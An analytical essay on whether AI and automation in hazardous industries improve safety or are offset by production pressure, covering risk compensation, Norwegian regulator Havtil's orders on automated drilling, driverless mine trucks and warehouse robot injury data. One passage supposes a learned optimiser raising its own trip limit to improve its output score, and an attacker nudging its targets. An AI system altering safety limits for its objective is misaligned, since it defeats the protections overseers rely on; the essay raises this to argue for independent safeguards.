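The best-known test of this view is a study of Munich taxis in the 1980s. Aschenbrenner, Biehl and Wurm compared otherwise similar taxis with and without anti-lock brakes in the same fleet. The taxis had 747 accidents over three years. The accident rate was slightly higher for those with anti-lock brakes, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Observers who rode as ordinary passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took sharper turns and kept to their lanes less accurately.

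Judging by the number of accidents, compensation looked complete. But if the accidents were about evenly divided between the two groups, chance alone could have shifted the ratio of their rates by around 15% in either direction. The Munich study is therefore good evidence against a large benefit, but it could have missed a small one.

Larger studies did find a small benefit. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009), a study for the American road safety regulator, estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced non-fatal crashes of passenger cars by 6%. It found almost no net effect on fatal crashes, because a rise in run-off-road crashes offset reductions in other types. Risk compensation may not explain all of that rise, since anti-lock brakes let drivers steer while braking hard, and a driver who swerves can steer off the road.

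Reviews covering many safeguards also suggest that people usually compensate only partly. An expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) concluded in *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990) that drivers' adaptation generally reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it. In *Risky business* (2000), Hedlund argues that people are more likely to compensate when they notice the safeguard, when it affects them, when they have a reason to change their behaviour and when they are free to do so.

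A better temperature controller meets all four of Hedlund's conditions unless a rule limits how far managers can move the target. Managers can see the steadier readings on a chart, the readings affect their decisions, higher output earns money, and they control the target. By contrast, software that finds leaks sooner along a remote pipeline gives the operator little reason to pump harder. Compensation is therefore likely to be much stronger for some uses of AI than for others.

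Companies may compensate for safety gains more or less than drivers do. They could compensate more because a manager who raises a temperature target is often in an office away from the plant, whereas a taxi driver who takes a corner too fast may be injured. But a well-run plant requires an engineering review before anyone changes an operating limit, a check that drivers don't face when they decide to speed up.

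### Industries that became safer and more productive

Some industries have become much safer while producing more, so production does not always use up the whole safety gain. According to the U.S. Mine Safety and Health Administration, accidents killed 260 American coal miners in 1970 and 12 in 2019. Over the same period, output rose by 15%, from about 613 million short tons to about 706 million, according to the Energy Information Administration. A 13% fall in deaths per ton would have kept total deaths level despite the higher output, but deaths per ton fell by about 96%.

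The industry employed fewer miners by 2019, but deaths per miner also fell by about 90%. These figures count accidents and leave out lung disease caused by coal dust.

One reason was a 1969 federal law that introduced regular inspections and stricter rules on ventilation and roof support. Another was that more of the coal came from surface mines, where no roof can collapse on the miners and methane does not build up in tunnels. Surface mining also produces more coal per worker, so the shift both raised output and removed hazards. But output per hour fell for much of the 1970s before rising strongly.

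The American Engineering Council's 1928 study *Safety and Production* found that the danger per hour worked in American industry had recently increased, but output per hour had increased much faster. Each unit of output therefore involved less danger, even though workers faced more danger in each shift.

The coal record contradicts the law of stretched systems if that law means that people use up every gain completely. It doesn't contradict Rasmussen's weaker claim that pressure to produce continually erodes safety margins, because inspectors and regulators were counteracting that pressure. Reason similarly argues that lasting improvement in companies requires continued commitment, technical competence and awareness of danger, even during long periods without accidents.

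How a company makes the plant safer also matters. *Beyond Normal Accidents* argues that extra protective equipment is among the most expensive and least effective ways to do it, and that the most cost-effective methods often make the system simpler. Its example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, partly melting the core.

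Removing a hazard also leaves managers with less to trade for production. If a chemical plant stops storing a toxic intermediate, it would have to rebuild the storage to bring the hazard back. A steadier controller leaves the hazardous material in the plant, and a manager can use up the extra safety margin in an afternoon by entering a new target.

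## The view that the safety effect is unproven and calls for caution

Many safety regulators and engineers who design protective functions think nobody yet knows whether learned systems make hazardous plants safer or more dangerous. They accept that AI could prevent accidents and that companies could use up this safety benefit. Since the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, they would limit a learned system's authority until it does. Elisabeth Lootz (2026), a principal engineer at the Norwegian regulator Havtil, said in the presentation *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)* that AI can help reduce risk, but only if companies understand and actively manage the risks it brings.

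### What companies told the British regulator

Some companies have already given AI a good deal of authority. For *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) collected 247 examples of AI use from 14 British sectors. An anonymous online survey from August to November 2024 produced 150 of them, and staff at the regulator, HSE, supplied the rest. The researchers used a language model to sort the descriptions into categories.

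| Use of AI | Share of examples | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Health and safety management | 25.9% | Drafting a risk assessment |
| Control of plant or equipment | 21.0% | Steering a quarry vehicle or a warehouse forklift |
| Monitoring of workers and workplaces | 16.2% | Warning a pedestrian who is too close to a vehicle |
| Maintenance | 3.6% | Finding signs of failure in inspection images |
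| Other | 33.2% | Descriptions that matched no category closely |

Examples of control include models that set fill-level limits in process plants. The true share of control may be higher than 21.0%, because the sorting was only about 84% accurate and most of the missorted descriptions covered several uses and ended up in "Other".

However, this is a share of the examples HSE received and can't be read as a share of British industry. The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn, and they say the sample isn't representative. Mines and quarries barely appear in it.

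The evidence on benefits is even weaker. The survey asked how AI had "helped improve" safety and productivity, which encourages respondents to report successes, and nobody measured accident rates before and after adoption. One respondent reported that GPT-4 wrote safety documents with over 90% accuracy. Managers at that organisation reviewed every document and did not use the model for high-risk operations. These precautions were sensible because a risk assessment that is 90% accurate can still omit a fatal hazard.

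The answers about risk are more useful, since a warning can be right even if it comes from an unrepresentative sample. Respondents worried about over-reliance, loss of skill, workers ignoring frequent alerts, cyberattacks, and AI behaving unpredictably in situations its training data didn't cover. Their precautions included human approval of safety-critical outputs, testing before use, backup safety systems without AI, and audits by third parties, which in some cases were other departments of the same company.

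For almost a quarter of the computer-vision examples, respondents did not know what type of AI they were using. A buyer who doesn't know that a camera system contains a learned model is unlikely to test it for the ways learned models fail.

### Why Norway's regulator urges caution

Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025), who all work at Havtil, examine a single industry in more depth, drawing on audits and meetings with oil companies and their suppliers since 2018. They start from the definition of risk in Norwegian petroleum rules, which since 2015 has included uncertainty as well as consequences. Suppose two drilling systems have the same estimated chance of failure, but one estimate is based on 20 years of records and the other on a few months of tests. Under this definition, the newer system calls for more caution because its estimate is more likely to be badly wrong.

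Lootz and colleagues credit much of the industry's long improvement in major-accident indicators to learning from incidents. Companies report near misses, investigate them and change their equipment or training. AI is not yet part of this process. When they wrote, the industry had no criteria for reporting an AI-related incident, and Havtil had received no reports and knew of no investigations. The lack of reports could mean either that AI had caused no trouble offshore or that a model had contributed to a leak and the company had recorded only a faulty valve.

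Bergh's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety* describes a hypothetical drilling company that lets a model detect kicks and respond to them automatically. A kick is an unplanned flow of fluid from the rock into a well, and it can develop into a blowout. If the training data contain few unusual kicks, the model may not recognise one and so may not respond.

Developers and managers often told Havtil that a person would notice and intervene. Markussen and colleagues explain in their report for the regulator that the standards for protective functions give little credit for this. A company should assume that a barrier that a person has to activate reduces risk by at most a factor of ten. It must also assume that a control function has a dangerous, undetected failure more than once in ten years, unless engineers have developed the function to a safety integrity level.

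Together, these limits mean that an organisation can claim at best one escalation in 100 years for a plant that relies on a learned controller and a watchful operator. Across 100 such plants, that would be about one a year. If each plant also had an independent automatic trip that failed once in 100 demands, the figure would be one in 10,000 years per plant.

Extra testing can't easily replace the trip. Markussen and colleagues note that software can receive too many combinations of inputs to test them all, and that engineers have no agreed way to calculate the probability of a dangerous hidden fault. Even years of trouble-free operation do not rule out such a fault. But conventional software has the same weakness, so this is an argument for independent protection around any complex controller. AI adds to the problem mainly by making wrong outputs harder to foresee and recognise.

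### What Havtil found in practice

Havtil's inspectors saw less caution than they had hoped for. In Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz warns that many developers came from other industries and knew little about major accidents or offshore work. Companies tended to assess each AI system in isolation, although a control room has several people and many systems that affect one another. Lootz and colleagues add that some projects consulted users late or asked them only about normal operation, and that some suppliers updated their products without telling the buyer.

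They also met developers who understood major hazards well. Some of these developers opposed using chatbots to retrieve company documents in high-risk work, because a small change in wording could distort safety-critical information. Havtil does not count how many projects were good or bad, and it plans its audits according to risk, so its inspectors probably see more than their share of weak projects. Their observations show that poor risk management exists, but not how common it is.

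In a May 2025 letter, Havtil told companies that its existing rules apply to AI. Tests must cover faults and accidents as well as normal operation, and a safety system that is required to be independent must stay independent if it contains AI. Because little is known about using AI safely in safety-related systems, Havtil wants companies to apply the precautionary principle, which here means acting cautiously without waiting for proof of harm.

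Equinor's use of Novos, an automated drilling control system, shows how hard it can be to enforce such rules. In June 2022 Havtil ordered the company to set criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, which was then running on five facilities. According to Havtil's *Order to Equinor technology development and use of digital well planning* (2025), Equinor confirmed in September 2025 that it had put Novos to use on several facilities and planned to add more. Yet it still rated the system "ready for first use", as it had three years earlier. Havtil called the expansion a serious breach. It gave Equinor until 1 June 2026 to show that Novos met the requirements, and barred it from using the system on further facilities before then.

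In February 2026, Vår Energi, another Norwegian operator, received a similar order to qualify its automated drilling systems before using them. Havtil also acknowledges in *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026) that such systems can reduce risk by making operations more consistent.

Havtil describes both companies' systems as automated but does not say how much they rely on machine learning, and it reports no accident caused by them. The orders are therefore evidence about how companies treat the rules for new technology, and only indirectly about AI. Years of drilling with Novos have to be compared with criteria set in advance before they count as evidence of safety. Equinor had not finished that comparison, though it might argue that the experience is evidence enough.

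Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) also reports on Equinor's programme for monitoring rotating machines. The dispute over Novos doesn't discredit that programme, because a model that monitors a compressor has much less control over equipment than a system that runs a drill.

Havtil has since widened its audits, according to the Vietnamese PetroTimes report *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí*. The regulator had found that Aker BP broke the rules on qualifying technology and managing risk in its plans for robots at Yggdrasil. An earlier Havtil survey found that many companies lacked a full overview of the AI they were developing, buying or using, including AI inside suppliers' products. Still, Havtil's *Annual Report 2025* describes the industry as maturing in its responsible use of AI.

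### Keeping the optimiser away from the trip

*Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) offers a general rule for limiting an AI system's authority. Koelemij, a consultant and trainer with more than 45 years in process automation, has little doubt that AI will improve industrial performance, but he thinks a system becomes dangerous because of its authority, however capable it is. A capable model that only gives advice about a reactor can mislead an operator, while one that can change the reactor's target values can overheat it.

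Taken literally, this goes too far. A poor controller is more dangerous than a good one with the same authority, and Koelemij himself writes that risk arises when capability and authority combine. He also accepts that advice can influence what operators do. More accurately, capability affects how often a system is wrong, and authority affects how much harm a wrong output can do before something stops it.

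Koelemij's practical rule still holds after this correction. He wants the usual separation of control and protection to apply to AI, so that a system may optimise a process but must not also protect it. The system should not be able to change trip settings, alter shutdown logic or bypass a safeguard.

A learned system that runs a distillation column might earn a higher score for more output. Every trip would lower that score, so if the system could also change the trip limit, raising it would improve the score. Even without that incentive, one misjudged liquid level would defeat both the control and the trip protection, much as one bad transmitter could disable several safeguards at Texas City.

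Koelemij adds a danger that ordinary reliability figures leave out. An attacker who alters the system's objective or data could make it shift target values a little at a time. Each change would look reasonable, and the plant would seem to run normally while its safety margin shrank. A trip that the attacker can't reach through the optimiser would still work.

The rule is harder to apply where stopping isn't safe. Markussen and colleagues give the example of the systems that hold a drilling rig in position. Shutting everything down would let the rig drift, so the rig needs an independent way to keep control.

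Some hazards also have no simple sensor to detect them. One British example in the HSE study is a vision system that prevents a refuse lorry's bin lift from moving when a worker is in the danger zone. A ban on AI in protective functions would remove this safeguard. A reasonable exception would allow a learned system to add a stop that did not exist before, provided that it can't restart the equipment or override another safeguard. Markussen and colleagues can imagine something similar in the longer term, where AI triggers safety functions that only a person can activate today.

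### The cost of waiting

Caution also has a downside if the present way of working is dangerous. Lootz and colleagues quote the head of a major Norwegian operating company as saying that the biggest risk with AI is failing to use it. His reason was partly commercial, since he expected AI to separate the industry's winners from its losers. But he also wanted AI to monitor safety barriers, because one agent could handle thousands of checks that programmers now write individually.

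In September 2025 a person died during a lifting operation at Equinor's Mongstad plant. Havtil was still investigating when it published its annual report. The death shows that people still die in ordinary work under existing methods, but nothing in Havtil's account suggests that AI would have prevented it.

Suppose that lifting accidents kill ten people a year in an industry, and a new crane system has an even chance of preventing three of those deaths or making no difference. Each year of delay then leads to 1.5 more deaths on average. If the system is instead as likely to cause three extra deaths as to prevent three, delay makes no difference on average, and a trial at a few sites is better than either a ban or general adoption. Not knowing whether the system will increase or reduce deaths is therefore a poor reason to wait if there are good grounds to expect a benefit and the system has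 few ways to do harm.

A requirement to prove an AI system safe before using it can also block the system permanently, because some of the evidence comes only from use. Companies can get some of this evidence through shadow operation, which means running the system on live data and recording its outputs without acting on them. This shows what the system would have done but not how the plant and its operators would have responded, so at some point a company has to give the system a little authority and watch closely.

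The case for caution seems strongest where existing safeguards work well and one error could kill many people. Norway's onshore petroleum plants are an example, since Havtil's indicators of potential major accidents there were at their lowest recorded level in 2025. The case is much weaker for a device that can only stop a crane.

### Where the three views part

Cautious regulators object that hardly anyone has measured whether AI reduces harm. They see avoided breakdowns and fewer people in dangerous places as evidence of better operation, but not as proof of a safety effect. People who expect AI to raise output and safety together treat the same results as evidence that it already does. Those who expect higher production to offset the safety gain may accept the results but doubt that they will last.

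Rasmussen and Woods expect production pressure to erode the safety margin, while the optimists think that well-run companies can keep much of it. Regulators can support fixed limits on authority without settling this dispute, because such limits guard against both bad models and ambitious managers. The Novos case suggests that somebody also has to check that companies respect the limits.

The three camps also disagree about whether anyone can show in advance that a learned controller is reliable. Some developers think good test results and a human supervisor are enough. Markussen and colleagues disagree and would rely on independent layers of protection that still work when the controller fails. Research on drift raises a different problem, because managers may later run the plant closer to its limits than it ran during the tests.

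Better data could narrow all of these disagreements except the one over whether a company may accept more risk in return for more output. Optimists seldom face that question, because they expect both safety and output to improve. Rasmussen was willing to let people work close to a boundary that they understood well, while Koelemij would give the optimiser no access to protective functions, whatever the gain. A company might know that a controller would earn it $20 million a year and add a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an explosion. Its shareholders and the people living next to the plant could agree on both figures and still disagree about whether to switch the controller on.

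## What mines with driverless trucks have measured

Mining companies that use driverless haul trucks have counted both accidents and output, so these mines are probably the best test of the three views. Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock from excavators to crushers and dumps, and a large one can weigh 400 tonnes. *Why Do Haul Truck Fatal Accidents Keep Occurring?* (Bellanca, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 91 fatal haul truck accidents in the United States between 2005 and 2018. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,070 driverless haul trucks were working worldwide by 2022, 706 of them in Australia.

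### How the system directs a truck

Staff survey the mine to make a digital map, then add lanes, loading points and dumping points. When the system sends out a truck, it reserves a stretch of road for it, and no other driverless truck may enter until that stretch is free. Trucks use satellite positioning to follow their lanes.

People still drive the water carts, graders and light vehicles. These vehicles send their positions to the system and carry a screen that shows where the driverless trucks are about to go. The system draws a virtual safety zone around each vehicle, and a truck brakes if its path would cross one. The trucks use radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to detect anything missing from the map, such as a fallen rock. A truck that detects an obstacle stops until a person authorises it to continue. It also stops if it loses its connection to the wireless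 network.

Little of this needs machine learning, because reserved roads, fixed lanes and automatic stops can all work by rules that engineers have written. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) studied one such system in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* and found that its trucks could not tell tumbleweed from a lane divider or a vehicle, or recognise a wet road. The safety record of these trucks is therefore mainly evidence about automation rather than machine learning. A learned vision system might stop less often for tumbleweed, but unlike a truck that stops for every object, it could also mistake a vehicle for something harmless.

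### 998 incidents at one mine

Pascoe and colleagues studied a mine in Western Australia that replaced its human-driven trucks with driverless ones between the financial years 2014 and 2018. Pascoe, who had helped to run a driverless haulage system, read the incident reports in the company's database and classified each by who or what was driving, what happened and which hazard was involved. He describes his doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), as the first evaluation of its kind.

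The researchers found 566 incidents involving manual trucks and 432 involving driverless ones. Manual trucks had 968 incidents per million hours of driving and driverless trucks had 866, which is 10.5% fewer. By the break-even formula, a mine that ran driverless trucks for 11.8% more hours than it had run manual ones would have as many incidents as before. The 10.5% is uncertain. If the incidents were independent of one another, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 21% fewer incidents per hour to 1% more.

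The differences between types of incident are much larger than the difference in the total. The rates below are calculated from the study's counts and overall rates, and leave out the less common types.

| Type of incident | Manual trucks, per million hours | Driverless trucks, per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 233 | 6 |
| Contact with another machine | 231 | 66 |
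| Failure to give way to another truck | 127 | 0 |
| Truck left its lane | No such category | 381 |
| Possible collision detected | No such category | 271 |
| All incidents | 968 | 866 |

Injuries fell by 97%, from 136 with manual trucks to three with driverless ones. Drivers had mostly hurt their backs, shoulders and necks, because they sat for long periods, drove over rough roads and were jolted when an excavator dropped rock into the tray. Those injuries stopped when there was nobody in the cab. The three people hurt around driverless trucks were lifting a fuel hose, testing a truck's braking system and touching a lidar unit that looked stationary but was spinning.

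Three-quarters of the driverless incidents were lane departures or detections of a possible collision. A human driver who drifts out of lane and steers back, or brakes for a grader, probably doesn't file a report each time. A brief drift also counts the same as a crash in the total. For both reasons, the 10.5% figure probably understates how much safer the driverless trucks were.

Another recording problem has the opposite effect and could make driverless trucks look safer than they were. Pascoe knew of some truck incidents that he could not find in the database, and discovered that the company had filed many driverless incidents under "financial" instead of "safety". Anyone who searched only the safety records would have missed them.

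The injury count also leaves out the control room. A controller told Pascoe that one person looked after about 25 trucks on average and that the work was relentless. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite research which found that controllers in several control rooms sometimes worked six hours without a break. Tired controllers are unlikely to appear in a database of truck injuries, although their mistakes can affect a whole fleet.

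### Why the published reductions differ so much

Two other figures suggest a much bigger improvement than 10.5%. In BHP's *Western Australia Iron Ore update* (2022), the head of the mining company's iron ore business said that driverless trucks at its Jimblebar mine had 75% fewer collision incidents than trucks at its mines that don't use driverless ones. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that Jimblebar's overall rate of truck incidents fell by more than 90% in four years.

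All three figures concern the same mine. Pascoe and colleagues did not name the site they studied, but Burgess-Limerick and colleagues identify it as Jimblebar and cite that study as their source for the 90%. The dates also fit, since BHP introduced driverless trucks at Jimblebar in 2014 and converted the fleet over the next three years, according to *BHP’s Henry signals new technology a focus in first speech*. The 10.5% and the 90% are therefore two calculations from the same incident reports, and BHP's 75% describes the same trucks.

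The 90% figure compares the whole site's rate of truck incidents in 2014 with its rate in 2018. The rate was 589 per million hours in 2014, rose to 858 in 2015, then fell to 724 in 2016, 540 in 2017 and 51 in 2018. Almost all of the reduction came in the last year, since in 2017 the rate was only 8% below its 2014 level.

Replacing the drivers can't explain a fall of that size if the driverless trucks had only 10.5% fewer incidents per hour throughout, because converting the entire fleet would then have cut the site's rate by only about 10.5%. The driverless trucks may have become much safer as the software and the staff improved, or people may have reported fewer incidents. The published numbers may also contain a mistake. Pascoe and colleagues report a site average of 921 incidents per million hours over the period, higher than the rate they give for any single year. An average can't exceed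 every value that goes into it, so either the hours or the yearly rates must be wrong, or they come from different data.

Neither the 10.5% nor the 90% deserves much confidence until someone resolves that contradiction. The fall in injuries is more robust, because it depends mainly on the difference between 136 injuries and three. If the driverless trucks had driven only half as many hours as the study implies, injuries per hour would still have fallen by about 95%.

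BHP's 75% figure covers only collisions. In the Jimblebar data, contacts with other machines were 71% less frequent for driverless trucks, close to BHP's figure. The similarity could be a coincidence, because BHP compared Jimblebar with other mines, where roads, traffic and equipment may differ. BHP gave no rates and did not define a collision incident.

Some companies count only events that could have killed someone. In *Laura Tyler at World Mining Congress 2023*, a speech for BHP, Tyler (2023) claimed a 90% reduction in such near misses at the company's Jimblebar and Newman mines. Staff have to judge whether each event could have killed someone, and the same slide or crash is less likely to kill when the cab is empty. This benefits drivers, but the count could fall without trucks crashing any less often.

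By October 2022, BHP's iron ore business had gone 11 years without a death, and just over 30% of its roughly 220 trucks were driverless. With no deaths to compare, its record can't show whether driverless trucks are less deadly than trucks with drivers.

### Output

Most of the output figures come from companies that run or sell driverless trucks. AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents* quotes BHP as saying that its driverless fleet was available for work 89% of the time and that the fleet's haulage costs were 20% below the average for its iron ore mines. BHP gave no availability figure for its manual trucks. The cost comparison has the same weakness as the 75% figure for collisions, because a mine with short, flat roads would have low haulage costs with or without drivers.

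Tonnage figures are larger but less informative. The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026) reports that 78 converted trucks at the Roy Hill mine have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to the mine's operator and the system's supplier. That is about 6.4 million tonnes per truck, but calculating a gain would require knowing how long it took and what the same trucks moved with drivers. Power Progress' *Komatsu reaches autonomous mining milestone* (2026) gives 11.5 billion tonnes for all the mines that use Komatsu's system, a cumulative total that would rise even without a productivity gain.

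BHP's iron ore output also rose by more than 50% in the decade to 2022, while its unit costs fell by about 40%. But most of its trucks still had drivers in 2022, and the company had improved its railway and port, so automation can explain only part of the change.

The most specific estimate comes from a simulation by Parreira, cited in *A Simulation-Based Risk Assessment Model for Comparative Analysis of Collisions* (Goli, Moniri-Morad and colleagues, 2025). In the simulation, driverless haulage raised production by 21.3%, mainly because the trucks spent more of their time working. No independent measurement at a mine confirms that figure, but it is useful for a rough calculation.

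If truck hours rose by 21.3% and the rates at Jimblebar stayed the same, total incidents would rise by about 9%, because the 10.5% lower rate would not offset the extra hours. Contacts between machines would fall by 65% and injuries by 97%. Someone who counts every incident could say that efficiency had outpaced safety, although far fewer people would be getting hurt.

There is a good case that driverless trucks improve both efficiency and safety, at least for injuries to truck drivers. Even doubling the trucks' operating hours would cancel only a tiny part of the safety benefit, because the extra hours would put nobody back in the cab. Managers can still trade safety for production where hazards remain, for example by raising the trucks' speed limit.

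### Figures from 2024 to 2026

Recent evidence on safety is thin, although many more trucks are now in use. Komatsu commissioned its 1,000th very large driverless truck in April 2026. The supplier EACON claims to have automated more than 2,500 trucks, which have driven 120 million kilometres. Its July 2026 announcement, *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia*, reports that six of its trucks had begun working without safety drivers at a gold mine. EACON said it would continue to evaluate their safety, but it published no incident rate for them or for the rest of its fleet. Releasing the number of injuries and collisions over those 120 million kilometres could give the industry far more evidence than the Jimblebar study did.

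Western Australia's official statistics don't show whether mines with driverless trucks are safer than others. *Quarterly Performance Snapshot for the Western Australian minerals sector* (2026), from the state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, lists no deaths and 143 lost-time injuries for January to March 2025, but these figures cover the whole sector and don't separate mines with driverless trucks from the rest. In *Reportable incidents*, the regulator warns that it hears too often of collisions, rollovers and uncontrolled movements at the state's mines, but it doesn't distinguish between driverless and manual vehicles.

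In a simulation by Goli and colleagues, an entirely driverless fleet was about 92% less likely to have collisions than a human-driven one. The researchers had assumed that driverless operation would prevent 99% of accidents, so the simulation was bound to show a large reduction. Its result therefore can't count as evidence for the 90% reduction at Jimblebar.

### New kinds of failure

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues examined 53 summaries of driverless haul truck incidents that mines had reported to the Western Australian regulator between 2010 and 2021. In 18 of them, a person drove another vehicle into a truck's reserved path, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten, a truck lost its grip on a wet road. An incident rate can't be calculated from the summaries because they don't include the hours driven, but they show how these trucks can still endanger people.

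A collision with a water cart in August 2014 was of the most common type. During a night shift, a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop round to an excavator. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, the intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground. A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware that the truck was about to turn. The truck detected the cart, but at about 40 km/h it could not stop in time. The cart's driver suffered minor injuries.

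Every driverless truck had the new intersection on its map, so only the person driving the water cart needed a sign to know it was there. A human truck driver might have signalled, slowed or called on the radio before turning. Suppliers later introduced software in Western Australia that predicts where other vehicles are heading, so trucks can slow down earlier.

The following year, the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum published a code of practice, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It advises mines to separate driverless trucks from people where possible, control changes to the system, and train everyone on site in the new hazards. It also advises suppliers to tell mines about any remaining risks. A mine may follow another method if it is at least as safe, but a court can use the code to decide what was reasonably practicable. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues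 think that existing guidance, including this code, pays too little attention to how people and the technology work together. They also say that manufacturers often tell mines little about what a software update changes, so mines have to put considerable effort into testing updates themselves.

Heavy rain caused a collision at Jimblebar in March 2019. Fully Loaded's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* reports that an empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. Nobody was nearby. The empty truck was travelling at 14 km/h and the loaded one at 27 km/h, according to Mining Technology. A state official said BHP had not lowered the trucks' speed limit because the rain was unexpected, and his department ordered the mine to prevent a repeat. The code of practice mentions stopping work in bad weather but gives no guidance on heavy rain.

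Human drivers can see the rain and slow down, and they warn each other by radio. A driverless fleet depends on someone in the mine noticing the wet road and on a controller setting a lower speed limit. If either is late, every truck on that road keeps going at the old speed. The automatic stop can also make matters worse if the tyres have lost their grip. In an earlier incident, a truck that had already lost traction braked hard, slid another 20 metres and came to rest about four metres outside its lane.

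The third event, in December 2019, involved people on foot. Two driverless trucks stopped after a trailer that supplied the wireless network failed. Two operators assumed the trucks had lost their connection and went to recover them by hand. According to AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks*, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost their connections and the system was keeping a safety zone around those vehicles. When someone switched off the last of those vehicles, the zone disappeared. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off while the operators were moving to board. One operator climbed into a cab and took control, while the other got out of the way.

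Every part of the system had worked as its engineers intended. The trucks were in a mode that let them restart by themselves, and the operators had not noticed the lights that showed this. The trucks' sensors did not detect a person about to board. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues argue that conventional risk analysis, which examines the effects of component failures, will miss accidents like this one. They recommend adding methods that examine how people and working components can combine to cause harm.

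Truck hours are a poor measure of exposure to these newer hazards. The people at risk are those who cross a truck's path or walk up to one that has stopped, so a mine would need to count crossings and boardings as well as hours. It would also need to track how people's behaviour changes as they come to trust the trucks. In one of the 53 summaries, a driverless truck braked for a light vehicle at an intersection, and the vehicle's driver kept going, passing less than ten metres in front of the truck. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues suspect that the driver was relying on the truck to stop, but it might not have been able to on a wet road.

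## What warehouses and factories have measured

Driverless trucks protect people mainly by removing the driver. Warehouses and factories with robots still employ many people alongside the machines, which can change how fast those people work. Injury records from these sites are therefore a good test of whether increased production cancels out the safety gain.

### Robots in Amazon's fulfilment centres

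In Amazon's robotic fulfilment centres, robots carry tall shelves to workers, who add or remove items, according to the National Safety Council, an American non-profit. In traditional centres, workers do more of the walking and heavy lifting. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, found 40% fewer severe injuries at the robotic centres but 77% more non-severe ones. Their data came from more than 140 American warehouses between 2016 and 2020, according to Such Science's *Warehouse Robots Cut Serious Injuries but Drive up Minor Ones, Study Finds*.

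An injury counted as severe if the worker missed work because of it, as with a broken bone or a bad fall. Non-severe injuries, such as sprains and strains, often put workers on lighter duties but did not cause them to miss work.

The researchers attribute the split to two effects of the robots. The robots took over the heavy lifting and long walks, which removed some causes of severe injury. But the work left for people became faster and more repetitive, which strains the body. George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025) reports that the researchers also read thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Workers at robotic centres found the work less exhausting, but some had to pick items two or three times as fast. Carrier Management (2020) cites an investigation by the news organisation Reveal, which put the picking target at about 100 items an hour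 in traditional warehouses and up to 400 in robotic ones.

The timing of the injuries supports this explanation. Non-severe injuries rose most at the robotic centres during busy periods such as the winter holidays and Prime Day, Amazon's summer sale. Workers also told staff of the U.S. Senate's HELP Committee, which handles labour policy, that these were by far the most dangerous times. Inexperienced seasonal staff could account for some of the rise, and Burtch and colleagues claim only that pace explains part of it.

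Amazon did not choose at random which warehouses would get robots, so warehouses with and without them may differ in other ways. In the working-paper version of their study, Ravindran, Burtch and Greenwood (2023) list their method as a triple difference, which compares changes at two groups of sites and then checks whether the gap between them varies with a third factor, such as busy and quiet periods. This removes many fixed differences between warehouses, but not the effect of a change in how they record injuries.

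That matters because a manager can get a severe injury recorded as non-severe by offering the injured person light duties instead of time off. If a warehouse has 100 severe and 52 non-severe injuries, and managers find light work for 40 of the severely injured, the records will show 60 severe and 92 non-severe injuries. Recorded severe injuries will have fallen by 40% and non-severe ones risen by 77%, although the same 152 people got hurt.

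Engadget reports that Reveal found a serious injury rate 50% higher at Amazon's robotic warehouses than at its others between 2016 and 2019. Moving injured workers to light duties instead of giving them days off would not have changed that rate, because Reveal counted injuries that led to either days off or job restrictions, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Reveal did not adjust for other differences between the warehouses, so robots may not have caused all of the gap.

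By contrast, Amazon says that both its recordable and its lost-time injury rates were lower at robotic sites in 2022. The lower lost-time rate is consistent with the findings of Burtch and colleagues. But with their percentages, total injuries would fall only if severe injuries made up more than about 66% of the total at traditional centres. Reveal's 50% increase would require a share of about 23%. Conditions may have changed by 2022, or one of these simple comparisons may mostly reflect which warehouses were chosen. The Senate HELP Committee later accused Amazon of manipulating its injury data, which is another reason to prefer figures that outsiders have checked.

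If the 77% increase in non-severe injuries is per worker and each worker handles twice as many items, these injuries fall by about 11% per item, although each worker is more likely to get a strain.

### Industrial robots and American injury rates

In factories, by contrast, robots appear to have reduced injuries. In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) used injury records that the U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) collected from about 80,000 employers a year between 2005 and 2011. They found that 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers in an area reduced injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, or 16% of the average. In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75 per 100, or 28%.

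The researchers did not know which plants had robots, so they estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries in 1990 and the number of robots each industry later installed nationally. An area with many car factories would have high estimated exposure. A local boom or a badly run plant could still distort the comparison, so they used robot adoption in nine European countries to isolate the part of the growth in robot use that came from better technology.

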